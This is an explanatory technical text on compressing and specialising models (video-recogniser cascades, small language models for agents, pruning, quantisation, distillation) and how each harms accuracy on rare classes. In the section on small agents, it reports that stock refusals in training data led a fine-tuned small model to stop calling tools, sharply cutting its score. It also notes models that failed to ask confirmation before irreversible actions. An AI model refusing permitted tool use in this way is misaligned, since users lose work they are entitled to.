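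The idea that models learn frequent patterns first has good support from artificial tasks where each input needs one skill. For real inputs it is a tendency, and some rare classes are easy to learn, as with the wildlife images. A developer can use this tendency to guess which classes a small model will get wrong, but still has to test the model on them.

### Specialising for a few minutes of video

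Inputs can be much more skewed over a few minutes than over a year. Shen and colleagues ran existing recognisers on 30 YouTube videos of everyday activities, such as cooking and cycling. The object recogniser could recognise 1,000 kinds of object, but in 90% of three-minute stretches, 15 kinds made up 90% of the objects it labelled. It labelled only one object per frame, so the real scenes were more varied than this.

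The team built compact networks by removing layers from large ones and shrinking the rest. One ran 3.6 times as fast as the original object recogniser on an ordinary processor. On an unskewed test of all 1,000 classes, it was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the original.

To specialise a compact network, the team trained it on the n most frequent classes plus a class called "other", which was a random sample of everything else. They used it as the first stage of a cascade, a system in which a compact model answers what it can and passes the rest to a larger model. The rule was simple:

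- If the compact model chooses one of the n frequent classes, the system returns that label.
- If the compact model chooses "other", the system runs the original model and returns its answer.

When ten classes made up 90% of both the training and the test images, the cascade was right more than 84% of the time, well above the original model's average. A specialised network can do this because it chooses among 11 labels instead of 1,000, so it has far fewer ways to misclassify a frequent input.

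The frequent classes change as a video moves from one scene to the next, so the system has to keep finding them. The team's algorithm, Windowed ε-Greedy, works as follows:

1. Run the original model on 30 inputs and count any class that appears at least twice as frequent. If the frequent classes nearly match those of the previous window, combine the two windows.
2. Estimate how accurate a cascade for these classes would be. For objects and scenes, it must beat the original model by 5 percentage points. For faces, where the original is already very accurate, it may be up to 5 points worse. If it falls short, keep using the original model and collecting labels.
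3. Retrain the last layers of a compact network for these classes, which takes about 14 seconds for objects and 4 for faces, and switch to the cascade.
4. On a random 1% of inputs (the ε in the name), run the original model as well, and compare its answer with any label the compact model gave by itself.
5. Go back to step 1 if the estimated accuracy drops below the limit, or if the original model disagrees with more than about half of the checked answers.

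The team tested this on faces in five videos.

| Video | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, Windowed ε-Greedy | Speed-up on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | 93.2% | 93.5% | 4.1× |
| *Good Will Hunting* | 97.6% | 95.1% | 7.8× |
| *Ellen Show* | 98.6% | 94.6% | 6.2× |
| *The Departed* | 93.9% | 93.5% | 4.2× |
| *Ocean's Eleven / Twelve* | 97.9% | 96.0% | 2.4× |

The speedups were even larger on an ordinary processor, at 2.6 to 11.2 times. But the error rate on the *Ellen Show* rose from 1.4% to 5.4%. The paper gives a single accuracy figure for each video, so readers can't tell whether the extra mistakes involved the main people or those who appeared briefly.

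The gains also depend on how long the skew lasts. In artificial sequences, the system ran 1.48 times as fast as the original model when the frequent faces changed every 30 seconds, but slightly slower when they changed every 10 seconds. When the inputs had no skew, it kept using the original model and lost no accuracy.

### How frequent classes absorb rare inputs

If the compact model labels a rare input as one of the frequent classes, the cascade returns that label without running the original model. A larger or better original model therefore can't fix these errors.

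The team's formula for estimating the cascade's accuracy includes these losses:

accuracy = p × a_in + p × e × a* + (1 − p) × a_out × a*

Here p is the share of inputs from frequent classes, and a* is the original model's accuracy. The compact model labels a share a_in of the frequent inputs correctly and wrongly labels a share e of them "other". It correctly labels a share a_out of the rare inputs "other". These then go to the original model, so recall on rare inputs is a_out × a*.

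Suppose the compact model absorbs 20% of rare inputs into frequent classes and the original model is right on 70% of the rest. Recall on rare inputs is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If the cascade is right on 95% of frequent inputs, its total accuracy depends heavily on the mix:

- 90% frequent, 10% rare: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 56% = 91.1%
- 50% frequent, 50% rare: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 56% = 75.5%

Recall on rare inputs is 56% in both cases. If the original model is right 70% of the time on every class, the cascade loses 14 points on rare inputs, but in both cases it is more accurate overall and meets the 5-point margin for objects, so the algorithm would keep using it. The cascade would miss that margin only if frequent classes made up less than about 49% of inputs.

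The average can also hide one class that does much worse than the rest. Shen and colleagues measured a_out in advance, averaging over ten random choices of frequent classes, because they found that it depended mainly on the number of classes. But if 20 rare classes occur equally often, and 19 always reach the original model while one never does, a_out is 95%. A rare class that looks like a frequent one, such as wolves where coyotes are common, is the least likely to reach the original model.

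Random checks, which are meant to detect that the scene has changed, don't solve the problem. Among 10,000 inputs at the 90/10 mix, 1,000 are rare and the compact model absorbs 200 of them. If the system checks 1% of answers, it checks two of those 200 on average, and there is a 13% chance (0.99^200) that it checks none. Two is too few to trigger step 5, which requires the original model to disagree with about half of the roughly 90 answers it checks.

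Operators who care about a rare class should therefore read the individual disagreements as well as count them. They may also need to check more answers. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of 200 absorbed inputs, they must check 1.5% of answers, but for 20 absorbed inputs they must check 14%. It is more efficient to concentrate the checks on the frequent labels that the rare class resembles, or to pass on the compact model's low-confidence answers.

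The mix of classes in the training data affects how many inputs the compact model classifies itself. In one experiment on *Friends*, the team trained the compact network with the same skew as the video, which was usually very high. The system ran faster but lost about 30% in accuracy. With so few "other" examples in training, the network too often gave frequent labels to "other" inputs. The team's standard settings were far less skewed, with frequent classes making up 50% of the training images for faces, 60% for objects and 70% for scenes. With the 60% setting, the object cascade stayed accurate when frequent classes made up anything from 50% to 90% of the test images. The training data for a specialised model should therefore contain a much higher share of rare inputs than the model will receive in use.

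### Small models trained on logged calls

Language models now offer a similar way to save money. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. Many agents send every step to a large model, including simple steps such as extracting a date.

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, propose replacing many of these calls with small models, which in 2025 meant most models with under 10 billion weights. They argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities, and that running a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Their method has six steps:

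1. Record the agent's calls to the large model and its answers, leaving out direct conversation with people.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove private data.
3. Cluster the calls to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on the recorded examples, sometimes by distillation from the large model.
6. Retrain it periodically on new records.

The authors estimate that small models could reliably handle about 40% of the calls in one open-source agent, 60% in another and 70% in a third. They based these figures on their judgement of what each agent does and did not test the replacements. They expect small models to struggle with some tasks, including debugging and handling errors that follow no set pattern. These tasks may make up a small share of calls, but a mistake in one of them can ruin all the steps that follow.

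The proposal is weakest on rare calls, because its third step is to find common ones. A kind of request that occurs once in 10,000 calls has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 10,000. If it appears only once, it won't form a cluster.

Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a large model always understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that developers can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break problems into steps too simple to need broad understanding. This is plausible for routine steps, but the small model can still get a difficult step when a request is one that nobody foresaw when dividing up the work. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends much the same process of logging, clustering and fine-tuning, but says that large models remain better at safety-critical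 judgement when inputs differ greatly from the training data.

The other main objection is economic. A company that runs one large model for many customers can keep its machines busy, while a specialised model may often sit idle and still need staff to maintain it. This depends on the case and remains unsettled.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) shows how a small model can be better on average but worse on the cases that matter. Wang fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 11,621 recorded decisions by a larger system that chooses which carers to contact about a home-care shift. A professional scheduler judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision. The results below are weighted to represent the full test.

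| | Original system | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Wrongly approved, of carers the scheduler would reject | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Wrongly rejected, of carers the scheduler would approve | 9.8% | 2.4% |

In 1,000 decisions, these rates mean about 26 more wrong approvals and 48 fewer wrong rejections than with the original system. The original system is therefore better if a wrong approval is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Some of the wrong approvals may be harmless, since Wang notes that people contact fewer carers than language models do even when all the carers are suitable.

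The difference in wrong approvals was barely visible when Wang scored both models against the recorded decisions, and became clear only when a person supplied the right answers. The training data may have contributed to the difference, because Wang removed recorded rejections that did not cite a firm conflict. The test also covered only 880 of the 1,604 decisions set aside for it, because the other prompts were too long. No agency had yet used the model in live work.

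An even cheaper approach is to replace the language model with a simple classifier. In *TRACER*, Rida (2026) trained one on a large model's logged answers and let it take over once the two agreed often enough on held-out calls. With 150 kinds of customer request, agreement on the calibration data was 95.2%, just above the 95% threshold, so the classifier took over completely. Agreement on the test data was only 93.0%.

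Every test request belonged to one of the 150 kinds, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier would handle anything else. In use, it would give any new kind of request one of those 150 labels, just as Shen and colleagues' compact network assigned rare images to the classes it was trained on. Rida's system collects new training examples from the calls it still sends to the large model. Once the classifier handles every call, the system sends none, so new kinds of request wouldn't be logged with a correct label.

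In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) come closer to testing calls that are missing from the logs. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on examples from a simulated office. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on new kinds of task with distracting extra tools, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. The training therefore helped with unfamiliar calls too, but less than one would expect from the 99% score on familiar ones.

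Safe habits transferred less well. Training was meant to teach the model to ask for confirmation before any action it couldn't undo, such as sending an email or placing an order. A model trained without labels showing which tools were irreversible associated this habit with particular tool names, and lost much of it when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. When a request could refer to more than one contact, no version of the model learned to ask which one the user meant.

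Stock refusals in public training data taught the small model not to call tools at all. Its score on part of an outside test fell from 88.0 to 31.4, while its results on familiar tasks still looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals raised the score to 84.8.

Other studies found mixed results with unfamiliar tools. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that fine-tuned small models also improved on outside tests. In *Toolcompass* (2026), agents trained to match known sequences of calls became more efficient, but they completed fewer tasks in unfamiliar apps than agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. An agent that only copies known sequences may not experiment with a new tool. Letting a small model ask for help made a large difference in *R2V Agent* (2026), where the model succeeded on 64.6% of tasks in a text-based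 game by itself and 98.2% when it could pass steps to a larger model.

Developers can run a similar test on their own logs by removing every call to one tool, or every call of one rare kind, training the small model on the rest and then running it on the removed calls. For high-cost calls, they should record whether the model acts, replies with a question or passes the call on, because a confident wrong action is usually the worst outcome.

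### Pruning for one person's classes

Class-aware pruning removes the weights that matter least for the classes a particular user encounters. *CRISP* (2023) scores each weight by its importance to the user's preferred classes and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It reports that earlier methods, which removed whole channels, had difficulty staying accurate when they removed a large share of the weights. *Fine-Pruning* (2026) applies the same idea to one user's data, for speech as well as images.

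The classes a user has met so far may not include the most important one. Suppose a phone app that identifies mushrooms adapts to a forager who has photographed only edible ones. It could discard the weights that distinguish a poisonous lookalike, and it would then label that mushroom as edible unless it has an "other" class or can pass the photo to a larger model.

Pruning also can't always separate classes cleanly. *On the creation of narrow AI* found that a network's skills often aren't located in distinct parts that developers can keep or remove. Developers who prune a model for a few classes should therefore test both the classes they meant to keep and the high-cost ones they assumed the user would never encounter.

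## Pruning and quantising an image classifier

Developers who need a network to keep recognising every class usually compress it with a rule that ignores classes. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value in a limited set. Some classes depend heavily on a few weights, so the same compression can greatly reduce accuracy on one class without affecting another.

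### Why a uniform rule hurts classes unequally

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the difference with an approximation from calculus. It concerns the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, which is high when a network gives the right answers a low probability. If compression changes the weights by d (a list with one entry per weight), the average loss of a group of inputs, such as a class, changes as follows:

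increase in the group's loss ≈ g · d + ½ d · Hd

Here g is the group's gradient, the slope of its loss for each weight, and H is its curvature, which describes how fast those slopes change. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the cube of d. With the same omission, the team's main theorem sets an upper limit:

increase ≤ (size of g) × (size of d) + ½ × (largest curvature) × (size of d)²

The weight change d is the same for every group, so any difference in harm comes from the groups' gradients and curvatures.

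Rare groups tend to have larger gradients. Training ends near a point where the average loss is flat, but the loss of each group need not be flat there. If 99% of the training images belong to one group and 1% to another, the slopes only have to cancel out:

0.99 × g(frequent) + 0.01 × g(rare) = 0, so g(rare) = −99 × g(frequent)

The rare group's gradient is 99 times as large as the other group's, but the proof covers only two groups. With three, the gradients of two large groups could cancel each other out and leave a small group with no gradient.

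A large gradient means that pruning can change a group's loss a lot, but the loss may rise or fall. The two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, so a weight change that raises one group's loss through the gradient term lowers the other's, and pruning could happen to help the rare group. The curvature term usually raises the loss whichever way the weights move.

Curvature tends to be high for inputs the network is unsure about. For a two-class classifier, the team's limit on curvature includes the quantity p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, about 25 times less. A small disturbance can change the label of an image that the network classifies by a narrow margin.

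The researchers tested the theory on UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs, with a network that predicts one of five ethnicity labels. Pruning hardly changed accuracy for "White" (42% of the photographs), and raised it at high sparsity. Accuracy for "Others" (7%) was much lower before pruning and fell drastically. This fits the theory, but "Others" is a catch-all label, so it is probably hard to recognise for reasons besides its small size.

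Tran and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by training networks to have the same loss on every group. In one test, a small network with 90% of its weights removed had an accuracy gap of 13.4 percentage points between its best and worst age groups. Training the pruned network this way cut the gap to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. With 70% of the weights removed, the gap grew slightly. A network can equalise its losses by getting worse on its best groups, so developers should look at each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

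Some compression methods change the weights far more than others. The table shows the size of the change for normally distributed weights, with no retraining and a quantisation grid that extends four standard deviations either side of zero.

| Compression | Size of the change, relative to the weights | Its square, which scales the curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.9% | 0.008% |
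| 4-bit quantisation | 15% | 2.4% |
| Pruning 30% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Pruning 50% | 27% | 7.1% |
| Pruning 90% | 75% | 56% |

On this estimate, 8-bit quantisation disturbs the model far less than any useful amount of pruning, while 4-bit quantisation is comparable to removing about a third of the weights. The loss formula is reliable only for small changes, so it can't predict the damage from 90% pruning. Retraining also lets the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones.

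### What happens to ImageNet's 1,000 classes

Hooker and colleagues began this line of research in 2019. Networks trained in the same way differ by chance, so the team trained 30 for each setting. For each class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They compared the results for pruned and unpruned networks using Welch's t-test, which estimates how likely a difference between two averages is to arise by chance. They counted a class as affected if the p-value was 0.05 or less, meaning that its accuracy had changed by more or less than the average. *Balancing Act* (2023) also defines unequal harm by comparing how much accuracy each group loses.

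The researchers compared the label that the 30 unpruned networks gave each image most often with the one that the 30 compressed networks gave it most often, and counted the image as changed if the two differed. This method does not require knowing the correct label.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Changed images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
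| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, weights only | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, all calculations | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only four points but significantly affected 637 classes. Some of these classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. Using 8-bit calculations throughout gave the same accuracy as pruning 30% of the weights, and affected 119 classes.

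At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make about 50 of the 1,000 classes appear affected. The 58 classes for 16-bit storage are therefore no real evidence of harm, and the 68 for 30% pruning are weak evidence. Subtracting 50 from the other counts leaves roughly 590 classes for 90% pruning and 70 for the fully 8-bit version. On CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with ten classes, 90% pruning appeared to affect two, and chance alone would make at least two appear affected about 9% of the time.

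A statistically significant effect can also be very small. If a class's accuracy typically varies by 3 points between training runs, 30 networks on each side are enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 points, which is less than one of the 50 test images in each class. The count of affected classes shows how widespread the effects of compression are, but a developer also needs to know how many points each class lost.

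Many of the changed images would probably have changed even without pruning or quantising. Storing weights in 16 bits barely alters a network's calculations, yet it produced more changed images than 30% pruning did. Most of these are likely to be photographs on which any two groups of networks might disagree. Comparing two sets of 30 unpruned networks would give a baseline for this disagreement.

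The ImageNet results also provide little evidence about rare classes, because ImageNet's classes are similar in size. They do show that compression affects some classes more than others. As mentioned earlier, one in five of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. When the recorded label is wrong, a pruned network that stops predicting that label may have improved.

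### Noisy and unusual photographs

Pruned networks also perform worse than unpruned ones on poor-quality images. Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned networks on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial faults such as blur, fog and noise to ordinary test photographs.

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Loss at 90%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 4.1 |
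| Altered brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 5.4 |
| Out of focus | 49.77% | 47.49% | 44.69% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 12.6 |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 16.9 |

The paper reports the losses as shares of the unpruned network's accuracy, but measured in percentage points, only three kinds of noise caused markedly larger losses. For the nine other image faults in the paper's results, 90% pruning lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, not much more than on the original photographs. Cheap cameras produce a lot of noise in dim light, so developers should test a pruned network on pictures from the camera it will use.

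The other test used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. Pruning reduced accuracy from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative loss of 60%. But the unpruned network classified only about 67 of the photographs correctly and the pruned one 27, so neither was useful on this set.

### Hair colour in photographs of celebrities

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights raised the overall error rate from 5.30% to 6.61%.

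| Kind of error | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed blond women | 19.09% | 26.78% | +7.7 | +40% |
| Missed blond men | 62.65% | 67.92% | +5.3 | +8% |
| Other women labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | +0.3 | +6% |
| Other men labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | +0.5 | +50% |

The paper highlights the 50% rise in men wrongly labelled blond and links it to the scarcity of blond men. But this error affects men who aren't blond, and the error rates imply that they make up about 98% of the men in the test set. The rise amounts to about one extra mistake for every 200 of them. Blond men, the rare group, lost fewer points of recall than blond women, mostly because the unpruned network already missed nearly two thirds of the blond men. Training on so few examples reduced recall for this group much more than pruning did.

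The results for age are clearer. The error rate rose by 2.1 points for older people and 1.1 points for younger people, and the share of non-blond older men labelled blond rose from 1.1% to 2.3%.

The same study suggests a way to find affected images when nobody has labelled the groups. For each image, an auditor counts how many of the original networks and how many of the compressed ones give each label, then adds up the absolute differences. If 28 of 30 original networks answer "blond" and 2 "not blond", while the compressed ones split 12 to 18, the score is 16 + 16, or 32. People can then inspect the highest-scoring images first. The method requires training many copies of each version, which takes a lot of compute. A developer with a single pair of models can only look for inputs on which their labels differ.

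### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical images are a more direct test, because some diseases appear hundreds of times as often as others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two collections of chest X-rays, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. Classes had from under 100 to over 70,000 training images. The team trained 30 networks on each collection, then removed the smallest 5% to 95% of each network's weights without retraining.

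The metric was average precision (AP). To calculate it for one disease, the evaluator sorts all images from highest to lowest by the network's score for that disease, calculates the precision at each true case, and averages the results. A perfect network scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of images that show the disease.

Mean AP over all classes did not fall significantly until sparsity reached 65% on one collection and 60% on the other. Rarer diseases generally lost 20% of their AP at lower sparsity than more common ones. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which this happened was 0.61 on the smaller collection and 0.93 on the larger, where 1 is a perfect match. Rarer diseases also tended to lose a larger share of their AP at 95% sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 on both collections.

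As well as depending on how common a disease was, the drop in the classifier's performance tended to be similar for diseases that often appear in the same patient. Emphysema is much more common than pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest), but the two often occur together, and pruning affected performance on them similarly.

On the smaller collection, the team also picked out the 5% of test images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these images as in the others. Six radiologists rated 240 X-rays and gave those with high disagreement slightly worse scores for label accuracy, image quality and difficulty. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents them as a finding.

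Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, asked whether the pattern depends on how developers choose the weights to remove. They used the smaller X-ray collection and ISIC-2019, a set of skin images with eight kinds of lesion. In the X-rays, the most frequent class had 507 times as many training images as the rarest, and in the skin images 54 times. The team tested two network designs and four pruning methods at sparsity levels up to 95%, with three training runs of each:

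- L1 pruning removes the smallest weights.
- Random pruning removes weights at random.
- SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss depends on it, and removes the weights with the lowest scores.
- GraSP tries to keep the weights that the network needs in order to go on learning.

Rarer classes generally lost 20% of their AP at a lower sparsity than common classes did, and they had lost more AP at 95% sparsity. This held for every pruning method, on both datasets and with both architectures, though individual classes sometimes broke the pattern. SNIP usually preserved performance best. L1 pruning did well at low and moderate sparsity, where it slightly outperformed SNIP in one of the four combinations of architecture and dataset, but its performance collapsed suddenly at higher sparsity. GraSP lost some performance immediately and then declined slowly, while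 random pruning ruined the networks even at low sparsity.

This ranking mixes the effect of the pruning method with the effect of training after pruning. The researchers applied L1 and random pruning to finished networks and did not retrain them. They applied SNIP and GraSP to a general-purpose network, then trained the remaining weights on the medical images. SNIP's advantage over L1 could come from choosing better weights or from the training that followed. The researchers acknowledge this in their methods section, but in their conclusion they credit the use of gradients. Comparing SNIP with GraSP, or L1 with random pruning, is fair because they treated both methods in each pair the same way.

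Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network trains on so many examples of common diseases that it learns several ways to recognise them, whereas recognising a rare disease depends on a few weights that no others can replace. The random pruning results support this, because random pruning removes weights regardless of size and so can't be targeting the small weights that rare classes might rely on. The team didn't test the explanation directly.

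Both medical studies measure losses in a way that exaggerates the difference between rare and frequent classes. In the test set that Khalid and colleagues used, 38% of the X-rays show no disease and 0.26% show the rarest class, so guessing gives APs of about 38% and 0.26%. Suppose a network has an AP of 70% for "no finding" and 10% for the rarest class. If pruning reduced it to guessing on both, AP would fall by 46% of its original value for the frequent class and 97% for the rare one, although the network would have lost all its skill at both. AP would fall by a fifth if the network lost 44% of its advantage over guessing on the frequent class, but only about 21% on the rare one.

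Part of the correlation with frequency therefore comes from the measure itself, especially at 95% sparsity, where the performance of L1-pruned networks has collapsed. Correcting the scores for guessing before calculating retention would remove this effect. The results are still a good reason to test rare diseases separately, but they don't show how much more skill the network loses on them. Rare diseases may also be harder to see. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) tries to separate these causes with a statistical model that includes each class's frequency, its complexity and its accuracy before pruning.

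Khalid and colleagues also examined heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Doctors may use them to check whether a prediction was based on the lesion or on something irrelevant. SNIP's heatmaps changed gradually as sparsity rose. At 95% sparsity, L1 pruning often produced faint or scattered heatmaps, because at least 99% of the gradients used to draw them had shrunk to almost zero.

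The pruning method affected how much the heatmaps deteriorated, but the rarity of the disease had no consistent effect. However, the team measured this on 500 images per collection, in which diseases appeared at their usual rates. Such a sample would contain about one X-ray of the rarest disease, too few to show whether heatmaps for diseases that rare remain reliable.

### Quantisation designed for skewed data

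Quantisation to 4 bits changes the weights much more than quantisation to 8 bits, and smaller changes are enough to cause mistakes on rare classes. A rounding error of 0.3 in a network's scores can change the answer if the correct class leads the next by only 0.2, as it may when the class has few training examples, but not if it leads by 2.0.

Chen, Yeh and Yang (2026), in *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling*, propose a method called EmaQ-LT for this situation. They show a 4-bit network with ten classes that was far more confident about its most frequent class than about its rare ones. Their method changes both training and the final scores:

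1. During training, it replaces each weight by its position on a bell curve, which spreads the weights more evenly over the grid before rounding.
2. It adjusts for differences in how widely each class's internal features vary, since these differences grow when classes have very unequal numbers of examples.
3. It gives more weight in the loss to classes that are too small for their features to vary as much as those of other classes. A statistical test for equal variance sets the cut-off.
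4. It corrects the final scores so that high confidence in frequent classes doesn't drown out the rare ones.

Chen and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing methods on artificially skewed collections of digits and small photographs. Giving rare classes more weight and correcting the scores can also help a full-precision network, so a better result for the 4-bit model doesn't necessarily mean that quantisation did less damage. To find out, developers can train a full-precision network in the same way and compare the two class by class. They should also check what share of the predictions for each rare class are correct, because raising the scores of rare classes usually produces more false alarms.

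### When pruning helps rare classes

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* that pruning can make a network better at classifying imbalanced data. They studied contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by giving similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture and different descriptions to unrelated pictures. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its descriptions.

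In the table, "imbalance" is the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest, and "gap" is the difference in accuracy between the most frequent fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

| Collection | Imbalance | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.93% | 91.52% | 1.54 | 1.28 |
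| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.24% | 81.31% | 5.69 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.12% | 54.93% | 7.11 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.21% | 65.12% | 8.47 | 7.21 |

Accuracy rose in every test, and rose most on skewed data. The gap usually narrowed too, but on heavily skewed CIFAR-10 it changed by far less than the variation between runs.

These results don't contradict the medical studies, because this kind of pruning is temporary. At each training step, the algorithm selects the smallest neurons and switches them off while the network processes the images. It then updates all the neurons, including those it switched off. The finished network keeps every neuron, so it is as large as one trained without pruning.

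According to Liao and colleagues, neurons that respond to rare features stay small because they get less training. Hiding these neurons during training makes the network do worse on images with those features, which increases the loss and leads to larger updates for those images. Hiding a neuron therefore gives it extra training, whereas removing it from a finished network deletes what it learned.

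The proof applies to a much simplified network and assumes that the hidden neurons are exactly the ones that respond to the rare feature. The experiments support the method more strongly than they support this explanation. A developer could use temporary pruning to train a better original model, but would then have to compress that model and test whether the improvement remains.

### Choosing between quantisation, pruning and a smaller network

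For most image classifiers, 8-bit quantisation is the best compression method to try first. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts weight storage by three quarters. Pruning 70% of the weights saves less, and it affected 372 ImageNet classes, compared with 119 and 144 for the two 8-bit versions.

Above all, developers should check the calibration set, the sample of images used to set the range of values for a fully 8-bit network. Hooker and colleagues used the first 100 training images, so at least 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no example in it. A random sample that small can easily miss a rare class too. If the missing class's images produce unusually large values inside the network, quantisation will cut those values off. Developers should add examples of every high-cost class to the calibration set. They should also test a 4-bit version separately, since good results at 8 bits are weak evidence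 that it will work well.

Moderate pruning makes sense when a quantised network is still too large, or when the hardware can take advantage of the missing weights. No single level of sparsity is safe for every network. In Holste and colleagues' study, average performance held up until about 60% sparsity, but performance on some rare diseases declined earlier. A sensible approach is to raise the sparsity in steps, retrain each time, and stop when the first high-cost class fails its pass mark. Developers should also test pruned networks on noisy images, and inspect the heatmaps if anyone relies on them. A network that passes after pruning needs another test after quantisation, because the damage from the two steps can add up.

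A smaller network runs faster on ordinary hardware, while scattered zeros in a large network often bring no speedup. The developer can also give rare classes more weight when training the smaller network. Hooker and colleagues wrote in 2019 that small networks trained from scratch were less accurate than pruned ones. That may no longer hold, particularly when a larger model guides the training. In Ahmed and Abbas's plant classifier, however, switching to a smaller network did more harm than quantisation.

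Because a smaller network is trained from scratch, it can fail on classes the original model handled easily. Developers should test every high-cost class and train several copies, since one good result may be luck. None of these studies compares quantisation, pruning and a smaller network at the same speed on the same rare classes, so a developer with a strict speed limit may have to build more than one candidate and run that comparison.

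## Distilling a small model without losing the rare classes

Distillation trains a small network (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). This usually makes the student more accurate on average, but the teacher has often learned from skewed data, and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes on rare classes.

### The distillation loss

The standard loss has one part for the correct label and one for the teacher's answer. Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, write it like this:

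loss = (1 − α) × H(label, student) + α × T² × KL(teacher, student)

- H is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct class. It is zero if the student is 100% sure of the right answer.
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's over all classes. It is zero if they match.
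- α is the mixing weight. At 0 the student learns only from the labels, and at 1 only from the teacher.
- T is the temperature. In the KL part, the developer divides both networks' scores by T before turning them into probabilities, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even.
- T² makes up for the temperature, which would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence on training.

Suppose the teacher's scores for a photograph are 5 for coyote, 3 for wolf and 0 for fox. At T = 1 these become probabilities of 88%, 12% and under 1%. At T = 4 they become 53%, 32% and 15%, so the student gets a clearer signal about which wrong answers are nearly right.

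Now suppose the photograph shows a wolf, but the teacher gives 90% to coyote, 8% to wolf and 2% to fox. With α = 0.9 and T = 1, the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities are a weighted average of the label and the teacher's answer:

- wolf: 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 8% = 17.2%
- coyote: 0.9 × 90% = 81%

The student therefore learns to answer "coyote" even though the label says "wolf". The label would win only if α were below about 0.55.

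Such obvious errors are uncommon in training, because a large teacher can usually classify all its own training images correctly. But a teacher trained on only five photographs of wolves may have memorised them and still mistake wolves in new images for coyotes. A student that imitates it closely will tend to make the same mistake.

### Average gains and losses on the worst classes

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-100-LT, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The teacher and student had the same 56-layer design, so the student's size could not explain any loss of accuracy.

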